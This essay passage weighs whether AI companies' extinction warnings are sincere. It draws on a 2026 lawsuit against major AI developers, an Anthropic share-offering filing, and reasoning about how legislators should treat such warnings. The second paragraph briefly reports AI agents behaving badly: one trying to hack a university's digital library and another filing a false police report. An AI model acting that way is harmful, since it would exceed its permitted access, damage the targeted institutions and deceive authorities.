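Extinction warnings can also cost a company money. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop them developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings against them and agrees with those warnings: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It quotes Altman's 2015 statement that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

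Besides making predictions, the suit describes the Hugging Face attack, one agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and another's false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs' announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its full headline but leaves out extinction. Like the senators who wrote about rogue agents in September, the plaintiffs seem to have judged that people would find a more specific danger easier to accept.

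A lawsuit like this is a bad result if the warnings were meant as advertising, but it is weak evidence of why anyone gave them. Altman could not have expected in 2015 that a court would read his joke eleven years later, and a company may accept some legal risk in return for publicity. Sacrifices that speakers knowingly made are better evidence of sincerity. Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic to publish his warning, so he is unlikely to have been trying to raise its share price.

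Even a warning in a financial document can have several motives. The complaint quotes a revised version of the filing that Anthropic made before selling shares to the public. In it, the company told investors that a catastrophic incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Investors might take that as a sign of the technology's power. But companies also have to disclose serious risks, and a company that has disclosed one is harder to sue for hiding it.

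None of this settles whether the warnings are true. Suppose a legislator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, then learns that companies would give the same warnings whether or not the danger was real. The warnings are then not evidence either way, so the legislator should stay at 5% and look to other sources for evidence of the danger.

The plaintiffs have the same problem in reverse. A court may hold Amodei to his 25% figure when it considers what Anthropic knew and did, but the figure isn't accurate just because he stated it. The complaint therefore also cites independent experts and the record of incidents. Legislators have more reason to trust those than statements by the companies or their critics, especially where outsiders can inspect the systems and publish what they find. Under Anthropic's draft, companies would pay the evaluators who examine them, so a legislator who distrusts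 the warnings should particularly want to change that provision.
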